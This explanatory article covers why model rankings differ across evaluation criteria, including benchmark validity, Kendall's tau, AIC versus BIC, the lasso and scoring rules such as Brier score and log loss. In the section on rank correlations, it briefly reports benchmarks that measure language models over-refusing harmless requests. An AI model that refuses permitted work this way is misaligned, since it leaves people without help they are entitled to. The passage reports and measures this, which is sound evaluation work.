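# Why a model that ranks first on one evaluation criterion may not rank first on others

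## Criteria, scores and rankings

In statistics and machine learning, a model is a procedure that turns inputs into outputs. Examples include an equation that estimates a house's price from its floor area and the system behind a chatbot, which turns a question into an answer. People who build, buy or regulate models compare them by scoring and ranking them, and the ranking depends on what the score measures. The most accurate model may be one of the slowest, and the model that matches past data most closely may forecast new data badly. The terms used to discuss this come partly from statistics and partly from psychological testing, where examiners have long had to ask what they can conclude from a test score.

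### From a property to a ranking

A *criterion* is a property on which people compare models, such as accuracy, speed or honesty. Scoring models on a criterion requires choosing a *metric*, the formula or procedure that turns the criterion into a number. For a house-price model, "accuracy" could mean the average error in dollars or the share of homes valued within 10% of the sale price. A model that usually comes very close but occasionally misses by half a million dollars scores well on the second metric but poorly on the first.

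A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a metric and a procedure for running and scoring models. A *ranking* lists several models in order of their scores on the benchmark. For GSM8K, a well-known test of language models, *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the property of interest, which is multi-step mathematical reasoning, from the task, a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric, an exact match with the answer key. Someone could accept the word problems as a fair sample of reasoning and still object to the metric, since a correct answer in an unexpected format can fail an exact match.

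A metric can differ greatly from the criterion it is meant to measure. One example is the best-known metric for ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs that drove much of the progress in computer vision. It counts a model as correct if the official label is among the model's five guesses. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) illustrates the problem with a photo of a dog sitting on a street, labeled "miniature schnauzer". The guesses "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" count as correct, while two other schnauzer breeds, a terrier, a mailbox and a street sign count as wrong, though all five are sensible guesses.

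### A house-price example

Even after an analyst has chosen a metric, "good" can mean at least three things for a house-price model. *Fit* is how closely the model matches the data used to estimate it. *Prediction* is how accurately it forecasts observations outside those data, such as next month's sales. *Inference* is drawing correct conclusions about the process behind the data, namely which features of a house affect its price and by how much.

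In *Machine Learning* (2017), Mullainathan and Spiess compared how well models fit and predict house values, using homes from the 2011 American Housing Survey. They estimated each model on 10,000 homes, using 150 variables, and then tested it on 41,808 others. Among the homes used for estimation, ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a linear equation, accounted for 47.3% of the variation in house values (on a logarithmic scale). The lasso, a linear method that shrinks the weights on variables and drops some variables, accounted for 46.0%. On the other homes, the lasso did better, accounting for 43.3% of the variation, compared with 41.7% for least squares.

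That reversal is small. The two mean squared errors on the new homes differ by 0.018, and each has a standard error of 0.025, although the difference may be steadier than those figures suggest because both methods were scored on the same homes. The random forest, a method that averages many decision trees, clearly did worse on new homes than on those used for estimation. It accounted for 85.1% of the variation in the homes used for estimation and 45.5% in the rest, so the first figure was far too high as a forecast of the second, though the forest still predicted better than either linear method.

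Neither percentage is enough to answer a question of inference, such as how adding a second bathroom would change the price of a house. Large houses tend to have more bathrooms, so a model that puts most of the weight on floor area can give nearly the same valuations for existing homes as one that puts it on bathrooms. But the two models would give quite different estimates of the effect of adding a bathroom.

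### Four models on two criteria

Suppose a company tests four house-price models. The figures are invented.

| Model | Homes valued within 10% of sale price | Rank on accuracy | Valuations per second | Rank on speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | 1 | 40 | 3 |
| B | 79% | 2 | 200 | 1 |
| C | 74% | 3 | 90 | 2 |
| D | 65% | 4 | 30 | 4 |

Model A beats B on accuracy and loses to it on speed. That is a *rank reversal*. A and C make another one.

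To put a number on how far the two rankings agree, go through the models in pairs. Four models make six pairs. In four of them (A and D, B and C, B and D, C and D) the more accurate model is also the faster one, so the two rankings put the pair in the same order. In the other two (A and B, A and C) the order is opposite. *Kendall's tau* is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs:

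tau = (4 − 2) / 6 ≈ 0.33

Tau is a *rank correlation* that ranges from −1, when one ranking is the reverse of the other, to 1, when they are identical. The other common rank correlation, *Spearman's rho*, is calculated from the difference between each model's two ranks. Here the differences are 2, 1, 1 and 0, and their squares add up to 6. With n = 4 models, the formula 1 − 6 × (sum of squares) / (n(n² − 1)) gives a rho of 0.4. Tau and rho usually agree in direction but are not interchangeable, so a tau from one study should not be compared directly with a rho from another.

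Both measures ignore the size of the gaps, so the 3 points between A and B count as much as the 9 points between C and D. Both are also crude on short lists. If the speed ranking were random, 9 of the 24 possible orders would still give a tau of 0.33 or more, so four models are too few to show that accuracy and speed go together.

Rankings of many models can reveal a real conflict between criteria. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks and computed Spearman's rho between the rankings. Some of the benchmarks reward a model for refusing harmful requests, and others penalize it for refusing harmless ones, which researchers call over-refusal. Desai and colleagues scored both kinds so that higher was better, and still found a strong negative correlation between their rankings. Models that ranked high on refusing harmful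 requests tended to rank low on avoiding over-refusal.

### Lower scores and changed orders

Models can keep the same ranking on a new test even when they all score lower, so a drop in scores doesn't by itself make the old ranking worthless. Suppose the company tries its four models in another city and every accuracy score falls by 12 points, to 70%, 67%, 62% and 53%. The old scores were a poor guide to the new ones, but the models stayed in the same order, so the tau between the old and new rankings is 1.

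Freiesleben and Zezulka recount that a team led by Benjamin Recht built a new ImageNet test set in 2019, following the original method of collecting images, and ran well-known models on it. The models' performance fell by about 11% to 14%, but their ranking held.

Model rankings can also change while the topic stays the same. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) introduces a search tool that finds test items relevant to a given use. It reports that, on questions about Hinduism, models at the top of a multiple-choice test could fall nearly to the bottom on passage-completion items. The two sets of items differ in format as well as content, so the reversal need not mean that the leading models knew less about Hinduism than their scores suggested. But a buyer who had only one of the rankings could have picked a model that came near last on the other.

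Whether a change in ranking or a general drop in scores does more harm depends on the decision. A company that will buy one of the four models regardless of their scores needs the ranking to stay the same, but can tolerate lower scores overall. A lender whose rules require 80% of valuations to fall within 10% of the sale price needs the scores themselves to stay high. None of the four models would meet that requirement in the second city, even if their ranking stayed the same.

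### Reliability and validity

*Reliability* is the consistency of a procedure's results when it is repeated. The textbook chapter *Measurement, Again* describes one way to check the reliability of a test for people, which is to give it to the same people twice and see whether they rank in a similar order. For models, repeating the procedure may mean using a new sample of test items or having another laboratory run the same benchmark.

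When two models have similar scores, the choice of test sample alone can determine which ranks first. If the 82% and 79% in the table came from 100 homes, each would have a standard error of about 4 points, more than the gap between them. With 10,000 homes, the standard error would be about 0.4 points. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

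Small differences in procedure can also change rankings. Desai and colleagues compared their rankings with those of HELM, an earlier large benchmark study. The average rho was 0.74 on ten shared benchmarks, but 0.25 on four others, where models wrote free answers that had to match a key exactly. Desai and colleagues attributed the lower figure to formatting, since HELM's prompts had included worked examples and theirs had not. Both averages are rough because the two studies shared only three models, and swapping two neighbors in a ranking of three lowers rho from 1 to 0.5.

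*Validity* is the extent to which a score supports the claim someone bases on it. The National Research Council's *Tests as Measurements* (1999), on school testing, says validity depends on both whether a test measures what it purports to measure and whether the conclusions people draw from the results are appropriate. A reliable test, one that gives the same ranking when rerun, can fail on either count. For example, an item in BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The passage does not give the answer, so the correct choice is "not answerable". A model might pick John because it is biased or because it reasons poorly. Desai and colleagues found that rankings by BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning tests than with rankings on other bias tests.

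Freiesleben and Zezulka treat validity as a property of the inferences drawn from a test's scores, not of the test itself. BBQ scores, for example, might be decent evidence about a model's reasoning but poor evidence about its bias.

*Predictive validity* is one of the two kinds of validity that matter most for rankings. It is the extent to which test scores predict a separate outcome the test is supposed to indicate, such as job performance. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) examined the predictive validity of four popular tests of common sense by comparing 23 language models' results on them with their results on eight other tasks that require unstated everyday knowledge. The tests predicted results on a couple of the tasks fairly well and on most of the others poorly or inconsistently. A model's rank on a test differed from its rank on a task by six places on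 average. Some of the task sets were small, one with only 31 items, so part of that difference is probably noise.

*Convergent validity* is the extent to which different tests of the same property agree. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks of the same capability, such as reasoning, ranked models in broadly similar ways, whereas benchmarks of refusal or of bias often agreed weakly or not at all. They do not take this as proof that the tests are bad, because a word like "bias" may cover several properties that need not occur together. Tests can also agree without measuring the property they are meant to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two mathematics tests whose scores correlate no better with each other than with a geography quiz. Such tests may be measuring general ability rather than mathematical ability in particular.

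### Best on this test, best for this use, best overall

"Model A is best" can express claims of very different strength. The weakest is that A is *best on this test*, meaning that it would also score highest on new items of the same kind. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, this holds if the test data are independent of the models (for instance, nobody trained on them), the items are drawn independently from a single population, and there are enough of them.

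To say that A is *best for this use*, one must also show that the order holds on the data and metric that matter to the user, and that the score reflects what the user gains or loses. An estate agent who values fifty homes a week won't notice that A makes 40 valuations per second and B makes 200, and should choose A. A website that revalues ten million homes every day cannot use A, because one pass would take about 69 hours, compared with 14 for B. For mortgage lending, Freiesleben and Zezulka's conditions for a sound decision would also require fairness across groups, which overall accuracy does not measure. Published evaluations often don't cover how well a system works for the people who use it. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites a review of 84 academic and industry papers, of which 83% covered technical performance and 30% covered human-centered evaluation. Lucas Theis and co-authors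 warned researchers who build image generators against assuming that a good result on one criterion carries over to another.

A model can be called *best overall* only if it wins on every criterion or if someone has decided how much each criterion counts. No model in the table wins on both accuracy and speed. B dominates C and D, meaning that it is more accurate and faster than either, so no weighting of the two criteria can put C or D first. The choice between A and B, which form the Pareto front, can't be settled from the test results alone. The company has to decide how much extra speed would make up for losing 3 points of accuracy.

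## Fit, prediction and inference

When an analyst compares several regressions of house prices, the one with the most variables will usually fit best because of how least squares works. The better fit is not evidence that the extra variables affect prices or will help to value the next house.

### Why an extra variable never worsens the fit

Least squares picks the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared errors on the data. Adding a variable can't increase that sum, because the new variable can have a coefficient of zero, which leaves the old equation unchanged. The sum nearly always falls a little, since any column of numbers has some chance correlation with the errors. R², the share of the variation in the estimation data that the equation accounts for, therefore never falls when a variable is added. With 50 houses, R² would average about 20% for ten columns of random numbers and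 would be 100% for 49 columns.

For this reason, R² can rank equations with the same number of variables but not equations of different sizes. *Subset Selection, Regularization, and Lasso* (Jakiela 2025), a set of course slides, recommends choosing between sizes with a method such as *cross-validation*. This method estimates each equation on part of the data, tests it on the rest, and repeats the process with different parts held out.

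Ding, Tarokh and Yang (2018), in *Model Selection Techniques*, ran a simulation in which the best-fitting model did not predict best. They generated time series in which each value depended on the previous three values plus noise, then fitted equations that used one to fifteen previous values as terms. The average error on the data used for fitting fell with every added term, but the error on new data was lowest at three terms, the true number.

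### Noise, bias and variance

Let Y be the price of a house with features x, f(x) the true average price of such houses, and f̂(x) a model's estimate of it. If the model's errors count by their squares, the expected prediction error (EPE) on a new house has three parts:

EPE = Var(Y) + [E f̂(x) − f(x)]² + Var(f̂(x))

Suppose a thousand analysts each estimate the same equation on their own random sample of 50 houses and then value the same new house. The first term, *noise*, is the variation in price among houses with identical recorded features, which no model using only those features can predict. The second is squared *bias*, the square of the gap between the average of the thousand valuations and the true average price of houses with those features. The third is *variance*, the scatter of the thousand valuations around their own average.

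Adding a relevant variable usually lowers the bias, because the equation can come closer to the true one. It also raises the variance, because the analyst must estimate one more coefficient from the same 50 houses. A measure of fit like R² rises when the variable is added and includes no penalty for the higher variance.

Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, traces part of the difference between the two aims in the title to this formula. A researcher who is testing a theory wants as little bias as possible, since the coefficients are supposed to represent the process that the theory describes. A forecaster wants the smallest total, and will accept some bias in exchange for a larger cut in variance. (By explanation Shmueli means testing causal claims, which is narrower than inference in general, but the argument about bias applies to both.)

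### A wrong model that predicts better

It follows that an equation which leaves out a variable that really matters can predict better than the true equation. Shmueli's appendix gives the condition, from earlier work by Wu, Harris and McAuley. Suppose the true equation is linear and the analyst leaves out q of its variables. The smaller equation has the lower expected prediction error if

qσ² > β₂′X₂′(I − H₁)X₂β₂

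On the left, σ² is the variance of the noise. Each coefficient that least squares estimates adds σ² to the variance of the predictions, summed over the n observations, so leaving out q variables reduces this sum by qσ².

On the right, X₂ is the table of values of the omitted variables, with n rows and q columns, and β₂ is the list of their true coefficients. X₂β₂ is the omitted variables' contribution to each of the n outcomes. H₁ is a matrix that turns any column of n numbers into its least-squares fit from the variables the analyst kept. If X₁ is the table of those variables, H₁ = X₁(X₁′X₁)⁻¹X₁′, where the prime marks a transpose, which swaps rows and columns. I is the identity matrix, which leaves a column unchanged. So (I − H₁)X₂β₂ is the part of the omitted contribution that the kept variables can't reproduce. The right side is the sum of its squares, which is the squared bias, again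 summed over the n observations.

Suppose two predictors, x₁ and x₂, such as floor area and number of rooms, are standardized to mean 0 and variance 1 and have a correlation of 0.9. Let σ = 1 and let the true coefficient of x₂ be 0.3. If the analyst drops x₂, the left side is 1 × 1² = 1. Since x₁ accounts for 0.9² = 81% of the variation in x₂, 19% is left, and the right side is 0.3² × 0.19 × n = 0.0171n. With 50 observations the right side is 0.855, which is less than 1, so the wrong equation predicts better. With 500 it is 8.55, so the true equation predicts better. The switch from one to the other happens at about 58 observations.

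Dividing everything by n gives the error for an average observation:

| | n = 50, x₁ and x₂ | n = 50, x₁ only | n = 500, x₁ and x₂ | n = 500, x₁ only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Squared bias | 0 | 0.0171 | 0 | 0.0171 |
| Variance | 0.0400 | 0.0200 | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| Expected prediction error | 1.0400 | 1.0371 | 1.0040 | 1.0191 |

The bias does not depend on sample size, while the variance shrinks in proportion to 1/n. At both n = 50 and n = 500, the difference in prediction is small compared with the noise, but the difference in inference is larger. Without x₂ in the equation, the coefficient of x₁ includes 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 that is due to x₂. An analyst who reads the coefficient as the effect of floor area will be wrong by 0.27 on average at either sample size.

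When the analyst drops a single variable, the inequality means that the smaller equation predicts better if the variable's true coefficient is smaller than the standard error of its estimate. In the example, the standard error is 0.32 at n = 50 and 0.10 at n = 500. Shmueli lists several conditions that favor the wrong model: noisy data, small true coefficients, highly correlated predictors, and a small sample or a narrow range of values in the omitted variables. They favor it because they all make the coefficient small relative to its standard error.

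Ding and colleagues report a similar case from simulations in which the true equation had ten terms. The ten-term equation predicted best with 2,000 or 3,000 observations, but a shorter and therefore wrong equation predicted better with 100 or 500.

### Disagreements that more data won't settle

With a larger sample, the same model is again best for both aims in that example. In other cases the best models differ at any sample size, because the causes of an outcome aren't the same as the information a forecaster has. In one of Shmueli's examples, an explanation of a wine's quality would have to include the barrel, which a forecaster can't use while the grapes are still on the vine.

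Lucking-Reiley and co-authors studied 461 eBay coin auctions to find out what affects the final price, and left the number of bidders out of their regressions. That number very likely affects the price, but it also depends on the bidders' own choices, so including it would have distorted the estimated effects of the other variables. Someone predicting the final price halfway through an auction doesn't need to estimate those effects and can use the number of bids so far.

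Variables that help explain behavior can also fail to improve predictions. In the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest to predict how users would rate movies, a leading team tried adding information about actors and directors. The team thought these features partly explained viewers' behavior, but adding them didn't improve its well-tuned models at all, presumably because users' other ratings already contained the same information.

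### AIC and BIC

An analyst can't check the inequality directly, since β₂ and σ² are unknown. In practice statisticians use selection rules that they can calculate from the data. The two best known are the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). Both start from the *log-likelihood*, the logarithm of the probability or density that a model assigns to the observed data, which is another measure of fit and also never falls when a variable is added. Both then charge for each parameter:

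AIC = −2ℓ + 2d

BIC = −2ℓ + d log n

ℓ is the highest log-likelihood the model can reach on the data, d is the number of parameters that the analyst has to estimate, n is the number of observations, and the logarithm is natural. The model with the lowest value wins. From eight observations up, log n is more than 2, so BIC charges more for each parameter and tends to select smaller models.

Akaike derived AIC as an estimate of how badly a model will predict new data. BIC approximates a Bayesian comparison of how probable the data are under each model, averaged over the model's possible parameter values.

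For a single extra variable in a regression with known noise, AIC and BIC both reduce to a cutoff on the estimated coefficient. AIC selects the larger equation if the estimate is more than √2 ≈ 1.41 standard errors from zero. This agrees, on average, with Shmueli's inequality, under which the variable is worth including if its true coefficient is more than one standard error from zero. Sampling error adds 1 to the expected square of the estimate (in standard errors), so the break-even point for the square is 1 + 1 = 2. BIC's cutoff is √(log n) standard errors, which is 1.98 at n = 50, 2.49 at n = 500 and 3.72 at n = 1,000,000.

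In the example with x₁ and x₂, AIC would keep x₂ in about 32% of samples of 50 and 93% of samples of 500, while BIC would keep it in about 15% and 67%. Dropping x₂ gives better predictions at n = 50, so BIC more often selects the better model for prediction at that sample size, even though AIC is the rule designed for that purpose. If x₂ had no effect, AIC would still keep it in about 16% of samples of any size, while BIC would keep it in 5% of samples of 50 and 1% of samples of 500.

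Ding and colleagues compared the two rules on their simulated time series of 500 observations each. They measured efficiency as the ratio of the best available equation's avoidable prediction error to that of the selected equation, so a perfect score is 1.

| True process | Terms selected by AIC (average) | Terms selected by BIC (average) | Efficiency of AIC | Efficiency of BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
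| Three terms | 3.95 | 3.01 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| Ten terms | 6.99 | 4.02 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| No finite number of terms | 9.34 | 5.39 | 0.77 | 0.56 |

In the first row, BIC almost always found the true equation and also predicted better than AIC. In the last row, every candidate was a *misspecified model*, one whose assumed form can't match the process behind the data, and AIC predicted better because it allowed more terms. The middle row is evidence against choosing BIC simply because a true model is among the candidates. The true model was a candidate there, but with 500 observations BIC selected about four of the true model's ten terms, and AIC came closer to the right number.

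### Yang's theorem

A selection rule has *selection consistency* if the probability that it selects the true model goes to 1 as the sample grows, when the true model is among the candidates. (If several candidates are correct, the smallest counts as the true one.) BIC has this property, but AIC doesn't, because of the 16% of samples in which it keeps a useless variable.

*Minimax-rate optimality* is about prediction. A rule's worst-case error at a given sample size is its largest expected error in estimating f across all the true processes under consideration. The rule is minimax-rate optimal if, as the sample grows, its worst-case error shrinks as fast as that of the best possible procedure, up to a constant factor. AIC has this property, but BIC doesn't.

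Yang (2005), in *Can the strengths of AIC and BIC be shared?*, proved that no selection rule can combine BIC's consistency in selecting the true model with AIC's minimax-rate optimality in estimating the regression function. Yang also showed that averaging the predictions of several models with Bayesian weights isn't minimax-rate optimal.

In *Reconciling Model Selection and Prediction*, Casella and Consonni (2009) work through the argument in the simplest case, with one predictor and the equation y = βx + noise, where β is zero or positive. The rule either sets β to zero or estimates it by least squares. Let the noise have variance 1 and x have a mean square of 1, so the standard error of the estimate is 1/√n.

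The most powerful way to tell the two cases apart is to keep x when the estimate exceeds some cutoff of c standard errors, so we need only consider rules of this kind. If β is zero, a consistent rule's probability of keeping x must approach zero as the sample grows, so c must grow without limit, however slowly.

Suppose that at each sample size the true β is half the cutoff, or c/2 standard errors. The estimate will usually land near c/2, and as c grows it will almost never reach c. The rule will then nearly always set β to zero, giving a squared error of β² = c²/(4n). Always keeping x would give an expected squared error of 1/n. The ratio of these errors, c²/4, grows without limit, so the worst-case error of the consistent rule shrinks more slowly than 1/n. AIC avoids this because its cutoff stays at 1.41. The effects it misses are rarely more than a few standard errors, so the resulting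 error stays within a fixed multiple of 1/n.

The trade-off between the two goals can be quantified. Yang (2008), in slides for the talk *Understanding the Literature on Model Selection and Model Combination*, states that if the probability of keeping a useless variable falls to zero at the rate p, the worst-case error is at least of the order of (−log p)/n. A faster fall in that probability therefore raises this lower bound on the error. *Almost the Best of Three Worlds*, by van der Pas and Grünwald, reports that BIC misses the best rate by a factor of log n, while the switch criterion, which is also consistent, misses it by only log log n when choosing between two nested models of a common type. For a million observations, log n is about 13.8 and log log n is about 2.6.

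Casella and Consonni accept the proof but think it depends on very unusual cases. The β that causes the problem has to shrink as the sample grows, at a rate that keeps it just below the rule's cutoff. If it were always slightly above the cutoff, the rule would detect it nearly every time. They argue that statisticians normally compare tests on effects that stay a fixed number of standard errors from zero, and that for any such effect the error of a consistent rule shrinks at the rate 1/n.

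That is correct for each fixed number of standard errors, but the error is then roughly the square of that number divided by n, so it can still be several times larger than necessary. Suppose a company has data on a million house sales, and one variable has a true effect of three standard errors, which is not unusual. BIC's cutoff is 3.72, so the company would drop the variable in about 76% of samples, and the expected squared error would be about 7.3 times what it would be if the company always kept the variable. With AIC it would be about 1.3 times. But even the larger error is only about seven millionths of the noise variance, too small to notice when valuing houses. The theorem rules out a perfect rule, but this makes little practical difference to predictions for a single variable in a large sample.

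The conflict between prediction and inference may matter more when there are thousands of small effects, as in genetics. A 2022 blog post, *You can't achieve optimal inference and optimal prediction simultaneously*, suggests that the best score for predicting a person's risk of disease will always use more genetic variants than researchers can be reasonably sure about, though it notes that the theorem may not formally cover the methods that produce such scores. For inference, including too many variables is the worse mistake. Ding and colleagues point out that medical researchers deciding which genes to study in expensive experiments would do better with BIC, since AIC may select several whose effects are too small to confirm.

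### Letting the data choose between the rules

Yang's theorem is about the worst case. A less demanding goal is a rule that, for any one fixed true process, eventually predicts as well as the best candidate. BIC achieves this if the true model is among the candidates, and AIC does if no finite model is true. An analyst who knew which situation applied could therefore use the right rule. Liu and Yang (2011), in *Parametric or nonparametric?*, proposed the *parametricness index* (PI) to find this out from the data.

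The analyst first selects a model with BIC or another consistent rule. For that model and for each model that has one term fewer, the analyst then calculates

IC = (sum of squared errors) + r σ̂² log n − n σ̂²

where r is the number of coefficients in the model and σ̂² is the noise variance as estimated from the selected model. PI is the lowest IC among the smaller models divided by the IC of the selected one. If the selected model is true, removing any of its terms does serious damage and the ratio is large. If the selected model is only one approximation among many, its least important term hardly matters and the ratio is near 1. Liu and Yang proved that, under certain conditions, PI goes to infinity in the first situation and to 1 in the second. They suggest using BIC when PI is above a cutoff and AIC when it is below. In their simulations a cutoff of 1.2 worked well for choosing among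 subsets of variables, and 1.6 for choosing how many terms of a series to include.

For subsets of variables, the definition reduces to

PI = 1 + (t² − log n) / (r (log n − 1))

where t is the estimate of the weakest selected coefficient divided by its standard error. With 200 observations and three coefficients, BIC requires t to be above 2.3, and a PI of 1.2 requires it to be above 2.8. So the index measures how comfortably the weakest variable passed BIC's test.

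Liu and Yang tested the index on simulated data with 200 observations and eight candidate predictors. When three predictors had fairly large effects and the rest had none, BIC found the true model in 82% of samples and the median PI was 1.51. When all eight had the same modest effect, BIC found the true model in 12% of samples and the median PI was 1.05. The second situation is technically parametric, because the true model is one of the candidates, but Liu and Yang accept the index treating it as nonparametric, since nobody could reliably identify that model from 200 observations. The low PI was also a useful sign that inference would be unreliable. The 95% confidence intervals calculated from the selected model contained the true value only about 65% of the time.

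On real data, PI was mostly above 1.2 for a dataset on ozone levels and below 1.2 for a dataset on Boston house prices. The lower PI for the house prices means that no single set of variables stood out as the right one.

Switching between the rules gave results close to the better of AIC and BIC in these tests. This doesn't contradict Yang's theorem, because the combined procedure ends up using BIC when a true model is among the candidates. That makes it consistent, so the theorem applies to it too. Liu and Yang caution that their results cover only linear models with normally distributed noise, and that the best cutoff may differ when predictors are highly correlated or when there are nearly as many of them as observations.

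### The lasso

The same conflict arises with the lasso, which was the better of the two linear methods at predicting values in the American Housing Survey. The lasso chooses coefficients to minimize

(sum of squared errors) + λ × (sum of the absolute values of the coefficients)

The second term shrinks coefficients and drops variables, and λ sets its strength. The lasso therefore selects variables and estimates their coefficients in one step. Analysts usually choose λ by cross-validation, taking the value that gives the lowest error on held-out data.

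The lasso uses a single penalty, λ, both to select variables and to shrink their coefficients. A λ large enough to remove the useless variables also shrinks the coefficients of the useful ones too much, which harms prediction. Suppose there are 110 uncorrelated variables, of which ten have true effects of eight standard errors each and 100 have none. Least squares on all the variables has a total expected squared error of 110, in units of the error for one coefficient. The λ that predicts best reduces the total to about 34, but it keeps about 24 of the useless variables along with the ten useful ones. A λ that removes nearly all the useless variables shrinks each useful coefficient by about three standard errors, which raises the total error to about 100. An analyst who wants good predictions should therefore choose the lasso fit with about 34 variables, but would be wrong to conclude that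 all of them affect the outcome.

Correlated variables cause a further problem. If floor area and number of rooms have equal effects and λ is large enough to leave only one of them in the equation, which one remains depends on chance. Two analysts with different samples could select different variables yet predict equally well. When Mullainathan and Spiess estimated the lasso on different parts of the housing survey, the predictions were about equally accurate, but the selected variables varied. The variables selected in any one of those runs would have been poor evidence about what determines house prices.

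Cross-validation is part of the reason. Van der Pas and Grünwald note that its common forms behave like AIC in large samples, so it isn't consistent. In an experiment described in Yang's slides, cross-validation chose between two models for sorting observations into two groups. One used two informative predictors, and the other added a useless third. With 100 observations, 30 for estimation and 70 for testing, cross-validation picked the better, smaller model 83.5% of the time. When Yang added observations and split the additional ones equally between estimation and testing, the figure fell to 77.2% at 900 observations. The extra data had improved both models, so the difference between them became too small to detect reliably. When Yang instead raised the share used for testing to 90%, the figure at 900 observations was 97.6%. Most of the data should therefore go to testing when the goal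 is to find the right variables, but that split is a poor way to estimate a model that will make predictions.

Statisticians have developed versions of the lasso for inference. The adaptive lasso penalizes a variable less if a preliminary estimate of its coefficient is large, and under suitable conditions it identifies the right variables in large samples. Economists estimating the effect of one variable, such as the number of bathrooms, on a house's price often use the lasso only to choose the control variables. They run it once to find the variables that predict the price and once to find those that predict the number of bathrooms, then include both sets in an ordinary regression.

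### Reporting two dimensions

Many researchers treat a good fit as proof that a model predicts well. Shmueli cites articles in ecology, economics and information systems that drew conclusions about predictive power from R² or a similar measure calculated on the data used to fit the model. Shmueli and Koppius searched 1,072 papers from two leading information-systems journals and found 52 empirical papers that made predictive claims. Only seven of those built or tested their models in a way that could support such claims.

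Shmueli proposes treating explanatory power and predictive accuracy as two dimensions, instead of as opposite ends of one scale, so that every model has some of each. Ptolemy's astronomy, which puts the Earth at the center of the universe, would score low on explanation, but navigators used it successfully for centuries. Researchers should decide in advance which of the two to maximize, and then report both.

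Anyone can measure predictive accuracy on held-out data, but explanatory power has no equivalent test, so predictive accuracy is easier to report. R² measures how strongly variables are associated, not whether one causes the other, so the case for an explanation must rest partly on theory and on how the researcher collected the data. For the equation with x₁ alone, a report on both dimensions at n = 50 would give an expected prediction error of 1.037, slightly better than the true equation's 1.040. It would also warn readers not to interpret the coefficient of x₁ as the effect of x₁, because the coefficient may include part of the effect of any correlated variable that the equation omits.

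## How scoring rules weigh errors

The last section used squared error to score predictions. Other scoring rules are equally reasonable and can rank a different forecaster first, even when everyone agrees on what the forecasters should predict.

### Two sound scores with different winners

Suppose nine out of ten events happen. Forecaster A gave every event a probability of 0.99, and forecaster B gave every event 0.8. Two common metrics for such forecasts are the *Brier score* and *log loss*. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Log loss is the average of −ln q, where q is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. This is the negative log-likelihood per event, which researchers also use to compare generative models. Lower scores are better on both metrics.

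| | A (always 0.99) | B (always 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared gaps, nine events that happened | 9 × 0.01² = 0.0009 | 9 × 0.2² = 0.36 |
| Squared gap, one that didn't | 0.99² = 0.9801 | 0.8² = 0.64 |
| **Brier score** (sum ÷ 10) | **0.098** | **0.100** |
| −ln q, nine events that happened | 9 × 0.010 = 0.090 | 9 × 0.223 = 2.008 |
| −ln q, one that didn't | 4.605 | 1.609 |
| **Log loss** (sum ÷ 10) | **0.470** | **0.362** |

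Model A has the better Brier score, and Model B has the better log loss. The small sample does not cause this disagreement, because all four scores would not change with a million events, 90% of which happened.

Both metrics are *proper scoring rules*, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. If the true probability is p and the forecaster says x, the expected Brier score is

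p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = p(1 − p) + (x − p)²

which is lowest at x = p. The expected log loss, −p ln x − (1 − p) ln(1 − x), is also lowest there. Some plausible metrics fail this test. The average absolute gap between forecast and outcome has an expected value of p(1 − x) + (1 − p)x, a straight line in x, so if p is 0.9 the best forecast to give is 1. On that metric A would score 0.108 and someone who correctly said 0.9 would score 0.18.

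Always forecasting 0.9 would have beaten both A and B on the two proper scores, with a Brier score of 0.090 and a log loss of 0.325. But a proper score guarantees only that no forecast has a better expected score than the true probability. It doesn't determine how two wrong forecasts rank. A was too high by 0.09 and B too low by 0.10, so A ranks slightly ahead on the Brier score, where only that distance matters. Log loss rises much faster as a wrong forecast gets near 0 or 1.

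Real forecasts can also rank differently under different scoring rules. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) compares daily forecasts of solar flares. The Korean Space Weather Agency had a better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin, 0.184 against 0.193. But the agency's log loss was infinite, because it gave zero probability to at least one outcome that then occurred, while Trinity's was 0.587. The economist Reinhard Selten objected that log loss makes such a mistake "an unforgivable sin". Whether the penalty is too harsh depends on how the forecasts are used. It might be appropriate if a satellite operator takes no precautions when a forecast rules out a flare.

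### Elementary scores and Murphy diagrams

The disagreement between A and B becomes clearer if we ask what people would do with the forecasts. Suppose a user takes precautions whenever the stated probability is above some threshold θ. The *elementary score* at θ is

- 2θ for a false alarm (the forecast is above θ and the event doesn't happen)
- 2(1 − θ) for a miss (the forecast is below θ and the event happens)
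- 0 otherwise

A false alarm therefore counts θ/(1 − θ) times as much as a miss. At θ = 0.95 it counts 19 times as much, and at θ = 0.1 it counts a ninth as much.

With technical exceptions, every proper scoring rule for yes-or-no events is a weighted average of elementary scores, each with its own threshold θ. The Brier score gives all thresholds equal weight. Log loss gives each threshold a weight of 1/(2θ(1 − θ)), which is 2 at θ = 0.5 and 25.5 at θ = 0.98. The misclassification rate, the share of events on which the forecast was on the wrong side of 0.5, puts all the weight on that threshold.

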